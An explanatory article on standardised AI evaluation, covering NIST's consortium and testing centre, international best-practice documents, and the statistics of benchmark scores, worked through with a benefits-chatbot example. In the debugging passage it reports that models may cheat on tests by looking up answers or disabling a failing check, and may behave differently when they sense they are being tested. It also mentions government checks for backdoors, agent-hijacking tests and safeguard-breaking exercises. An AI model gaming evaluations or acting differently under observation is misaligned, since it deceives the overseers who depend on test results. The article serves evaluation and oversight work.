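# Standardised AI evaluation and sector testbeds: what they can and cannot measure

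## Who tests AI systems, and what a test result is used for

Standardised AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems with shared methods, so that people can compare results from different developers, laboratories and dates. Governments, standards bodies, universities and companies all take part, some by writing the methods and some by running the tests. Others, such as hospitals or benefits offices, mainly use the results to decide whether to buy a product and how closely to monitor it afterwards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, does much of the public work. NIST calls the whole activity TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

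The most common kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (called items) with a rule for scoring the answers. If an item has a single right answer, a short program can score it. If the answer is a paragraph of advice, testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Some items are tasks for an agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps, such as looking up a record, filling in a form and submitting it.

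A testbed is a controlled environment in which people try AI systems under set conditions, with or without a regulator. It may consist of data and software, equipment, or a working site such as a farm. A sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator or agency lets a company try out a product under supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. It may involve little measurement. A consortium is a group of organisations that work together under a common agreement, in this field mostly on testing methods.

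### A benefits chatbot, from score to daily use

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps people apply for public benefits, and reports that it correctly answered 455 of the 500 questions (91%) in a benchmark on benefits rules. A county agency tries the chatbot in a testbed and buys it. A neighbouring state's agency reads the county's report and also buys the chatbot. A year later, thousands of applicants use it. Nobody has behaved badly, but everyone who relied on the 91% score made at least one inference that the score cannot support by itself.

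The first inference is from the test items to similar items. The chatbot got 455 of the 500 test questions right, but applicants will ask other questions. A NIST report on the statistics of evaluation, AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, as the trade news site Executive Gov explains. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on the exact items in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is the expected share over the wider set of items that the benchmark is supposed to sample, and it has to be estimated separately. The estimate will be wrong if the 500 questions are a poor sample of what people ask. It will also be wrong if there is contamination, meaning that the model's training data contains test items or close copies, since the chatbot may have memorised them. One remedy is hidden test data, which testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on it. NIST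 has a programme for this called AITE.

The next step is to infer the ability named in the test's title from the score. Suppose the benchmark is called "Benefits Reasoning". Reasoning about benefits is the construct, the property the test is meant to measure, and construct validity is whether the test does measure it. The chatbot might reach 91% by recognising stock phrases from official guidance, yet be unable to work out what happens to a family whose income changes halfway through a month. If a judge model gives higher marks to long and confident answers, part of the score also measures length and confidence.

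Even if the chatbot does reason well about the rules, the third inference, from the ability to the job, still needs evidence. Real applicants do not arrive with well-formed questions, and they leave out facts that matter, such as a lodger or a second part-time job. The chatbot has to draw these facts out, enter them in the right boxes on the form, and hand the case to a human when it cannot handle it. The county tests this in its testbed by copying its application system, filling the copy with made-up records, having caseworkers play the applicants, and counting how many finished applications are correct. That count is much more direct evidence about the job than the benchmark score, though caseworkers, unlike many applicants, know which facts matter. If chatbots with higher benchmark scores also produce more correct applications, the benchmark has some predictive validity, meaning that its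 score forecasts a separate outcome that people care about.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) starts from the premise that requirements and evaluation methods vary a great deal from one application to another. The American National Standards Institute, in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Scores from two agencies would presumably be harder to compare, because each agency would have built its test to fit its own work.

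The last inference is from one site to another. The neighbouring state has different income limits, older software and more applicants who write in Spanish from a phone. The county's report cannot show whether its result would hold there, which is a question of external validity. The same question arises within the county if the legislature changes the rules in January and the company replaces the underlying model in March.

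Strong evidence for one inference does not strengthen the next. A benchmark of 5,000 well-chosen items would support the first inference much better than one of 500, but the neighbouring state would learn nothing from it about its old software.

A test can be repeatable even when the system it measures is unreliable. A test is repeatable if it gives the same result when run again, while a system is reliable if it performs as required each time under the conditions of its use. Suppose the chatbot has a 91% chance of answering any question correctly, afresh each time. If the benchmark is run ten times, the score will stay close to 91%, so the test is repeatable. But different questions will go wrong on each run, and an applicant who needs five correct answers in a row will get them only about 62% of the time (0.91 multiplied by itself five times), which is not dependable enough for a benefits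 office. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on the reliability of agents to NIST.

The draft they were answering sets out practices for automated benchmarks. NIST acknowledged in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". So the public bodies described below are still writing the testing methods that they and others use.

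### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST announced the consortium in November 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium. It started work in January 2024, and more than 280 organisations joined. According to MeriTalk, they include state and local governments, nonprofits and large technology companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Companies whose models may be tested therefore help develop the tests. This is normal in voluntary standards work, which depends on industry adopting the results, but it is a reason to check who wrote a method as well as what it contains.

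On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, widened its scope and called for new members. Six task groups are to do the work:

- The TEVV Zero Draft group prepares early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. The drafts then go to the private bodies that set standards.
- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group is to produce a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's programme ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).
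- A group on evaluation and measurement methods collects the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them.
- BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Its aim is to make language models usable for intelligence analysis.
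- The Documentation Cards group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and the tests done on them.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, shares approaches to measurement in those two fields.

In the benefits chatbot example, the first group concerns the third inference, from ability to job. The documentation templates would at least let the neighbouring state see what the county had tested. None of the six is specific to a sector like public services.

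NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) sets out the terms of membership. Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation, and contribute expertise, products, data or models. Only organisations can join, including foreign ones, and each must name in the agreement everyone who takes part, even informally. Organisations legally barred from signing a CRADA may get a different agreement. Members who describe their role publicly must use fixed wording, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

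If the chatbot's vendor mentions its membership during a sales pitch, the county learns only that the vendor signed a research agreement, not whether the chatbot works.

The consortium's progress is hard to judge. Its list of task groups describes plans, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST expected activities to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026.

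### The institutes that run tests

The consortium works on methods, while a separate centre within NIST is the US body that tests the most advanced models. The centre began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Later in 2026 NIST began calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on its web pages.

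The third name probably comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, it defines the new term as whatever US law already defines as AI. The new name therefore doesn't imply a new class of system or greater capability. Evaluations under the names CAISI and CAISSI come from the same body, and most of those published so far carry the older name.

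NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate as serving as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for backdoors and hidden malicious behaviour, and writes guidelines. The mandate does not give it power to license a model or stop a release.

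A March briefing by NIST (2026) describes the centre's work. The centre runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It coordinates tests for dangerous capabilities with other parts of government through a task force whose members include the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. It also evaluates new Chinese models soon after their release and attacks AI agents to see how easily an outsider can hijack them. Under memoranda of understanding, leading AI companies give the centre access to models before and after release and waive their terms of service so that its staff may try to break the safeguards. In return, the centre shares its results with the companies confidentially. Agreements with research groups such as METR and RAND give it access to private benchmarks.

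The centre's leadership has been less stable than its programme. Director Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The two have tested models together since both had "Safety" in their names. NIST lists joint work done before one model's release and further joint work from 2026.

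Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network works on the science of evaluation. Members have run joint testing exercises, and in February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, which the US centre announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The centre also said there that it would use the network to advocate for US interests, so the agreed practices are partly a product of diplomacy.

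### From safety to measurement

All four bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, and the wording of the American documents has changed similarly. NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gives the purpose as finding techniques and metrics that "promote development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use". The renaming notice from NIST (2026) keeps most of the sentence but drops "trustworthy" and "responsible", ending with "promote the development and use of AI".

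The US centre's work may not have changed much along with the wording. FedScoop judged in 2025 that its primary role looked "more or less the same", and its tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities support that view, since they would ordinarily be called safety tests but are now classed as national security work. The consortium's remit changed more. NIST lists investment and "economically beneficial adoption" among the consortium's concerns, alongside measurement and security.

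The purpose of a test affects how to read its result. When testers look for a dangerous capability, the serious mistake is to miss it, so they should put great effort into elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. A county choosing a benefits chatbot has the opposite worry, that the score overstates how well the product works, and it wants the chatbot tested with ordinary prompts and ordinary users. The same model could properly score high on the first test and low on the second, so quoting either score without the test's purpose would mislead readers.

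### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The current US programme follows the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Its section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" contains five requests. NIST, including CAISI, is to publish guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies are to support the science of measuring AI. CAISI is to hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare practices. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation are to invest in testbeds where researchers can pilot AI systems in secure, real-world settings, in areas such as agriculture, transport and healthcare delivery. The Department of Commerce is to convene the AI Consortium.

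In the plan's passage on adoption, the White House also called for regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence", where companies and researchers could test tools rapidly if they agreed to share data and results openly. It also wanted NIST to lead efforts in particular sectors to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". Such measurements would provide evidence on the third inference, which benchmarks of exam questions cannot do.

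The plan also says that evaluations can help define and measure performance and reliability in regulated industries, and that regulators should over time explore using them when they apply existing law. It does not make a test score a condition for selling a product.

The Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, checked all 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026 for *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It counted seven with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify. Evaluation was among the areas with more progress. CAISI had published several model assessments, and the National Science Foundation had funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems.

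CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. But Wilson Center researchers found no public record yet of how agencies use CAISI's findings in procurement or other decisions. They suggested that confusion within the industry about the relevance of benchmarks might explain the gap. If so, an official choosing a benefits chatbot from its scores has good reason to hesitate, because most published scores are relevant to the first two inferences, while the purchase depends on the other two.

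Evidence on the first two inferences comes from written protocols, measurement theory, benchmark audits and tests on hidden data. Repeated runs and comparisons between national institutes show how much a result varies between runs and between laboratories. Evidence on the job and the site comes from sector pilots, trials with people and observation after deployment.

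## What the written protocols ask of an evaluator

Several public bodies published testing protocols in 2026 to make test results comparable. The protocols are also evidence of how much specialists can agree on. They contain firm rules about record-keeping and a few serious mistakes, but they leave most of the choices that affect a score to the evaluator, who has to justify them.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

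NIST published AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is apparently still a draft. The NIST testing centre's news page listed no final version in early December, but this is weak evidence because the page did not list the January draft either. NIST wrote the voluntary practices mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems, and acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

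The draft has three stages, and researchers from Princeton University reviewed its numbered practices in their comment. In the first stage, evaluators state what the test is for (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks to match (1.2), taking account of the risk of contamination. The objective determines, for example, whether average or worst-case performance matters. NIST lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, suited to high-stakes assessments. A benefits office might want this measurement if it is worried about telling an eligible family not to apply, though the vendor would prefer to report an average.

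The second stage is the test itself. Evaluators design the protocol (2.1) by deciding on prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring. They follow four principles: comparability, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", which is NIST's name for elicitation. They document their settings and can run sensitivity analyses, such as rewording the prompts to see whether the score changes. They also track results across runs (2.3) and look for bugs (2.4).

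In the third stage, evaluators quantify their uncertainty (3.1). The estimate combines the variation in a model's answers when it repeats the same item with the variation in scores between different samples of items. NIST cautions that the analysis may still miss variation due to prompt format or the task's environment. Evaluators then share the details of the test (3.2), if possible with results for each item as well as totals. Releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model read and wrote, is another emerging practice. Finally, evaluators qualify their claims (3.3).

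A vendor that followed all three stages would report that its benefits chatbot answered 455 of 500 questions correctly (91%), on one attempt each, with the vendor's own prompt and under the benefits rules in force in March. It would also give a margin of error and state that no applicants had taken part, rather than reporting the percentage alone.

### The international network's version

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the document's completion. The network's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who test other people's models, usually with other people's benchmarks. It follows AI 800-2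 closely and often refers readers to it. The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institutes from ten jurisdictions that accepted the approach did not arrive at it independently. NIST (2026) had already said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, including the draft.

The network goes into more detail on the construct, asking evaluators to write an operational definition of what they are measuring, list what they exclude, and measure the component skills separately. A benchmark called "Benefits Reasoning" would separately test knowledge of the income limits, the ability to apply them when a family's income changes, and arithmetic. The network also asks evaluators to say whether they want to predict a real outcome or measure an abstract ability.

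They then survey the available benchmarks and read the items by hand where they can. They check for contamination and for saturation, which occurs when the leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. They also consider the benchmark's difficulty and look for a baseline such as human performance, because without one they cannot tell whether 10% is a good score or a poor one.

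The network acknowledges that automated scoring draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A short program can check whether the chatbot stated the right income limit but not whether a tired applicant would understand the explanation, so evaluators tend to leave clarity out of the test. The network therefore expects evaluators to justify automated scoring. If they use a judge model, it tells them to compare the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

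It is strictest about elicitation. Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings until the score improves must use different items from those behind the reported score. Otherwise they are fitting the prompt to the exam, which the network calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It suggests a three-way split: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final test, which nobody looks at during tuning. (The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can spare a smaller share for tuning.)

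Reporting a score only on held-back questions makes it less precise. If the evaluator holds back a quarter of the 500 benefits questions, the score is based on 125. At 91% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is then about 5 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for the full 500. The network recommends calculating how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, but it sets no minimum and does not say what evaluators with little money should give up first.

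The number of attempts can also change the score a great deal. The earlier chatbot, with an independent 91% chance of success on each attempt, averages 91%, which is the figure that matters to an applicant who asks once. If an item counts as correct when at least two of three attempts succeed, the expected score is about 98%. If one success in three is enough (a measure called pass@3), it is 99.9%. The network allows any of these methods, provided that the evaluator picks the one that suits the construct and reports it.

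Evaluators also record whether safeguards were on, how much reasoning effort the model was allowed, and which company served the model. The company matters because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one has compressed it to save money.

Evaluators debug throughout this process. A model may score well by cheating, for example by finding the answers online or disabling a check that it was failing. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested, and the network warns that a model can notice this without mentioning it. Evaluators should read transcripts, particularly of failed runs, and use automated scanners when there are too many to read.

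To catch a model that is being served incorrectly, the network advises checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This advice is sensible but carries a risk the network does not discuss. If evaluators look for bugs mainly when their results differ from the developer's, the errors they miss will tend to be those that keep results close to the developer's scores, making the outside test less independent than it appears.

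### The same prompt or the best prompt

Testing models under the same conditions (comparability) can conflict with getting the best performance from each one (elicitation). Suppose the county is choosing between two language models for its chatbot. With the same prompt, model A scores 88% and model B scores 82%. A tester then notices that B often formats its answers in a way the scoring program can't read. The tester rewords the prompt for B, and B scores 90%. The new prompt would change the county's choice from A to B.

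The network's protocol treats scoring separately from prompts and settings. Evaluators should always score every model with the same criteria, marking guides and graders. Prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators give every model the same prompt if they want to know how models respond to it, but they may adapt the prompt if they want to know what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of its ability.

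This settles which rule to follow but not how much to revise each prompt. The network asks evaluators to document each revision so that others can judge whether the test was fair, but it sets no common limit on revisions. If a tester spends a week on B's prompt and an hour on A's, the results partly measure the tester's effort. Giving each model the same number of revisions on the same tuning items would help, because it standardises how prompts are developed instead of the prompts themselves. Even then, the result would favour whichever model improves most under that kind of revision.

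The dispute mostly doesn't matter for a county buying a finished chatbot. The vendor's prompt comes with the product and applicants can't change it, so the county should test the product as supplied. This follows from external validity, also on the network's list, which means keeping test conditions as close as practical to the conditions of use.

### What the network leaves out

The network's document does not cover interpreting results or building new benchmarks. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents (although many of its practices apply to them), expert assessment of specialised work, and the newer "open-world" evaluations. The other two exclusions are propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do, and human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with AI than with what they already have,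 such as an internet search.

These exclusions cover most of what the county wants to know. Filling in and submitting a form is agent work, and the chatbot's habit of reassuring people who ought to see a caseworker is a propensity. Judging its advice on a disputed claim requires a benefits lawyer, and finding out whether applicants do better with the chatbot than with the county's website requires an uplift study. The network says it may cover these areas later, and it recommends combining automated tests with other kinds.

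In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 ("SI", for super intelligence, is the new federal term for AI). NIST's AI 800-2 is somewhat broader than the network's document, since it covers agents and includes a stage on analysis and reporting.

### TEVV-Athlon

AI 800-2 helps an evaluator run a benchmark well. The TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2) is NIST's method for building a custom assessment of any type of AI. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, the framework has four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. NIST describes the finished assessment as a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants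 to measure. Comments on the draft framework closed on 6 October 2026.

NIST illustrates the method with its own example. On a plain reading of the terms, the county might apply the method to the benefits chatbot by first writing down that it needs to know whether applicants end up with correct applications and whether difficult cases reach a caseworker in time. At this stage it would bring in caseworkers and lawyers as well as software staff, because the software staff may not know which errors cost people money.

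Then it defines the blocks and develops ways to collect data on them. One block could be the correctness of finished applications, another the handover of difficult cases, and a third the difference between English and Spanish speakers. The events could be a run of the 500-question benchmark and a week in which volunteers with real, complicated circumstances apply through a copy of the county's system. The tools could include a program that compares each finished form with one completed by an experienced caseworker, and a short questionnaire for the volunteers.

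At the third stage the county runs the events and collects the data. The chatbot might get 91% on the benchmark, while only 70% of the volunteers' applications are correct. At the fourth stage the county has to explain the gap. Perhaps the transcripts show that the chatbot seldom asks about lodgers. The county could then have the vendor fix this and repeat the volunteer week, or limit the chatbot to people who live alone, a choice it would not have had with only a single score.

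The freedom to choose events and blocks makes a TEVV-Athlon useful but also easy to abuse. An organisation that has already decided to buy a system can choose easy events, leave out inconvenient blocks and still complete a TEVV-Athlon. Corporate Compliance Insights therefore advises compliance staff to ask whether the evaluation could provide the information the organisation needed about the system in its intended use, rather than try to show that the system has "passed TEVV".

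NIST's work on formal standards suggests that it offers a framework here rather than a fixed set of tests because many individual tests are not ready to be standardised, although the general procedure apparently is. One of its "zero drafts" for standards bodies is to cover TEVV as a whole. NIST wants it to work alongside the testing standards of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. In the outline it published in 2025, NIST put the specific testing methods in an appendix, "given their diversity and, in some cases, lack of maturity".

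### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* for finished products built on large language models (LLMs) rather than the models themselves. Such products are closer to what a benefits office buys. The network points evaluators to the kit for advice on running a small trial before an expensive one, choosing between a judge model and a fixed scoring rule, and fitting the measure to the organisation's aims.

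The network's example of the last point is a hiring tool, which can be tuned for recall (missing few good candidates) or for precision (letting few weak ones through). The same choice applies to a chatbot that tells people whether they probably qualify for a benefit. With high recall, it wrongly tells few eligible families that they don't qualify, but more ineligible people fill in forms needlessly. An evaluator can measure both recall and precision, but the county has to decide which matters more.

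The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets requirements for developers of general-purpose models. As the network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. A test has internal validity if its result comes from what is being tested and not from a fault in the set-up, such as leaked answers. It is reproducible if another team can follow the description and get the same result. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so its wording has more legal weight than NIST's.

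The EU code also differs in requiring the developer to show that a result is valid, whereas NIST and the network describe steps that make a valid result more likely. External validity is hard to show because people use a general-purpose model in thousands of settings, and no single test can resemble them all. A developer might make a good case that a test is valid for one specified risk, such as help with cyberattacks, but the benefits office would learn very little from it about its own applicants.

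### Objections to the NIST draft

The most concrete criticism of AI 800-2 came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group that had tried out the draft. NFHA applied it to a test of how language models recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, the practice of directing buyers to different areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, describes the experience and concludes that the decisions with the highest stakes come in the first stage, when evaluators define what to measure. An evaluator can carry out every later practice well and still miss discrimination if nobody made detecting it an objective.

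NFHA wanted NIST to write that objective into the guidance for fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, and to call for results broken down by protected group. Without a breakdown, the benefits chatbot's overall score could hide weaker performance in Spanish. If 400 of the 500 questions were in English and the chatbot got 380 of them right (95%), it could get only 75 of the 100 Spanish questions right and still score 455 out of 500.

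Some of NFHA's other points came from its housing test. Staff who audited the raw data by hand found made-up statements and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a provider could withdraw the judge model, which would prevent others from repeating the test. It asked for contingency plans for that case, and for advice on what to do when an evaluation reveals harm.

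The Princeton University researchers praised the draft's structure but objected that it treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reliability to be a fifth design principle. They also asked that claims distinguish a system that works under human supervision from one that acts alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first but not the second.

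The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argued that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, where many of the people who rely on them have no technical training. NIST had partly anticipated this, since its announcement invited comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers, but the draft was still aimed mainly at technical staff.

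None of these comments has led to a visible change. NIST said at the start that it did not plan to publish the feedback, and it appears to have issued no reply or revised draft. The network's July document does recommend several attempts per item, and for tests of agents it refers readers to the Princeton group's research on reliability. It gives no guidance on testing for discrimination.

### What a claim to have followed a protocol proves

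Suppose the chatbot's vendor advertises that it tested the product in line with AI 800-2. The guidance is voluntary, so the vendor can say this without anyone having checked. The county should therefore ask for the records the protocol calls for: the stated objective, the version of the benchmark, the prompts, the number of attempts, the results for each item and, if possible, the transcripts. With these, another laboratory could repeat the test and see whether the vendor described it truthfully.

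NIST is trying to standardise part of this paperwork. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first of the zero drafts, appeared in July. It offers templates for describing datasets and models, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026).

Full records would show that the vendor ran the test as it stated. But the vendor also chose the objective. It may have defined the construct as the chatbot's accuracy on questions about published income limits, picked a sound benchmark, kept its tuning items separate, read the transcripts and reported the margin of error. The 91% would then be a good measurement of that accuracy, but the county would still not know whether people who apply through the chatbot get the benefits they are entitled to.

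## What measurement theory says a score can support

A benchmark score is based on a sample of possible test items and one of the system's possible answers to each, so different items or answers could have produced a different score. Measurement theory, which psychologists and education researchers developed for testing people, covers how much scores are likely to vary between samples and what else must be true before a score counts as evidence of an ability or of performance outside the test. The statistics are fairly easy, but most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, several of which nobody can check from the test data alone.

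### One score with two margins of error

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formalises the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The best simple estimate of both is the share of correct answers. Their margins of error differ because a claim about the wider set of similar items has to allow for chance in which items were included in the test.

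The algebra is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. A system's result on one item then has two parts: its average result if it answered that item again and again, and the random error of the particular attempt. The variances of the two parts add up:

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of times the system answers each one. B is the variance between items, meaning how much the system's chance of success differs from one item to the next. W is the average variance within an item, meaning how much repeated answers to the same item differ. If testers mark answers right or wrong, an item that the system solves with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to that average. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a 95% confidence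 interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so sampling them adds no variance. B is therefore zero, and the variance is W/(K × n).

Suppose the county writes its own test of 100 questions for the benefits chatbot. Fifty ask for a published income limit, and the chatbot always gets these right. The other fifty describe a family whose income changes halfway through the month, and the chatbot solves each of them with probability 0.4. Its expected accuracy is (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.70.

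An income-limit question adds no variance, since the chatbot never misses it. A changing-income question adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The average over all 100 questions is W = 0.12, so with one trial per question the variance of the score on these items is 0.12/100 = 0.0012 and the standard error is 0.035. This assumes that the chance of success stays at 0.4 on every attempt, and that a lucky answer to one question doesn't make a lucky answer to another more likely.

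For the wider population the county also needs B. The chances of success are 1 and 0.4, each of them 0.3 away from the average of 0.7, so B = 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is (0.09 + 0.12)/100 = 0.0021 and the standard error is 0.046. The extra assumption is that the county drew its questions independently and at random from a population in which half are of each kind, so that another draw might have contained 43 or 58 hard ones. (If the county had deliberately fixed the split at fifty-fifty, and the population really is split that way, the standard error would go back down to 0.035. Choosing items by kind, in known proportions, is a cheap way to make a test more precise.)

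Averaging ten fresh attempts at each question divides W by ten, to 0.012, and leaves B unchanged. The two variances become 0.012/100 = 0.00012 and (0.09 + 0.012)/100 = 0.00102.

| Trials per question | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.030 |

The 0.030 in the bottom row is the square root of 0.09/100. Further trials on the same questions cannot bring the error below this, but adding questions can. If the county can collect 400 answers, asking 400 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.023 for the wider population, while asking 100 questions four times each gives 0.035.

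The margin to report depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the driving knowledge test as a case where only the fixed items matter, because the authorities publish the questions and learners are supposed to know those specific questions. Benefits applicants don't choose their questions from a published list, so the county needs the wider margin. The earlier margin of 2.5 points for a score of 91% on 500 questions is the wider one.

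Even that margin is too narrow if the questions come in related groups. If the county had written ten questions about each of ten families, a chatbot that misread one family's situation could fail all ten questions about that family. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones adjusted for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. A benefits test that asks every question once in English and once in Spanish therefore probably provides much less information than the same number of unrelated questions would.

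Some testers try to remove W by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the product will run that way. At zero, the chatbot gives its most likely answer every time. If the changing-income questions had yes-or-no answers, its most likely answer to each would be wrong, and its score would fall from 0.70 to 0.50. Every repeated run would then give 0.50, which is the wrong score for the product as sold.

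### Hard items and inconsistent answers

The worked example gives the chances of success, but a real tester has to estimate them, and a single run is not enough. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 questions right out of 100. It may always solve those 70 and never the other 30, or it may have a 70% chance on every question. B and W add up to 0.21 in both cases. The first chatbot fails the same applicants every day, so the county could warn them or send them to a caseworker, whereas the second could fail anybody. Testers can only tell the two apart by asking the same questions again.

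A generalised linear mixed model, the method that NIST demonstrates, makes this separation for many systems at once. In a simple version, the chance p that a system solves an item depends on two numbers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The method estimates an ability for each system and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data. A wide curve means results differ a lot between items. The ability and difficulty together determine p, and p(1 − p) gives the inconsistency on that item. The method uses data from all the systems to estimate each item's difficulty, which is partly why it can be more precise than analysing each system alone.

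NIST's researchers applied a mixed model to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares the confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of all the results by the square root of the number of questions. This shortcut made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide (in the county's example, it gives 0.046 instead of the correct 0.035). For generalised accuracy, it was valid but imprecise. Running more trials per item narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

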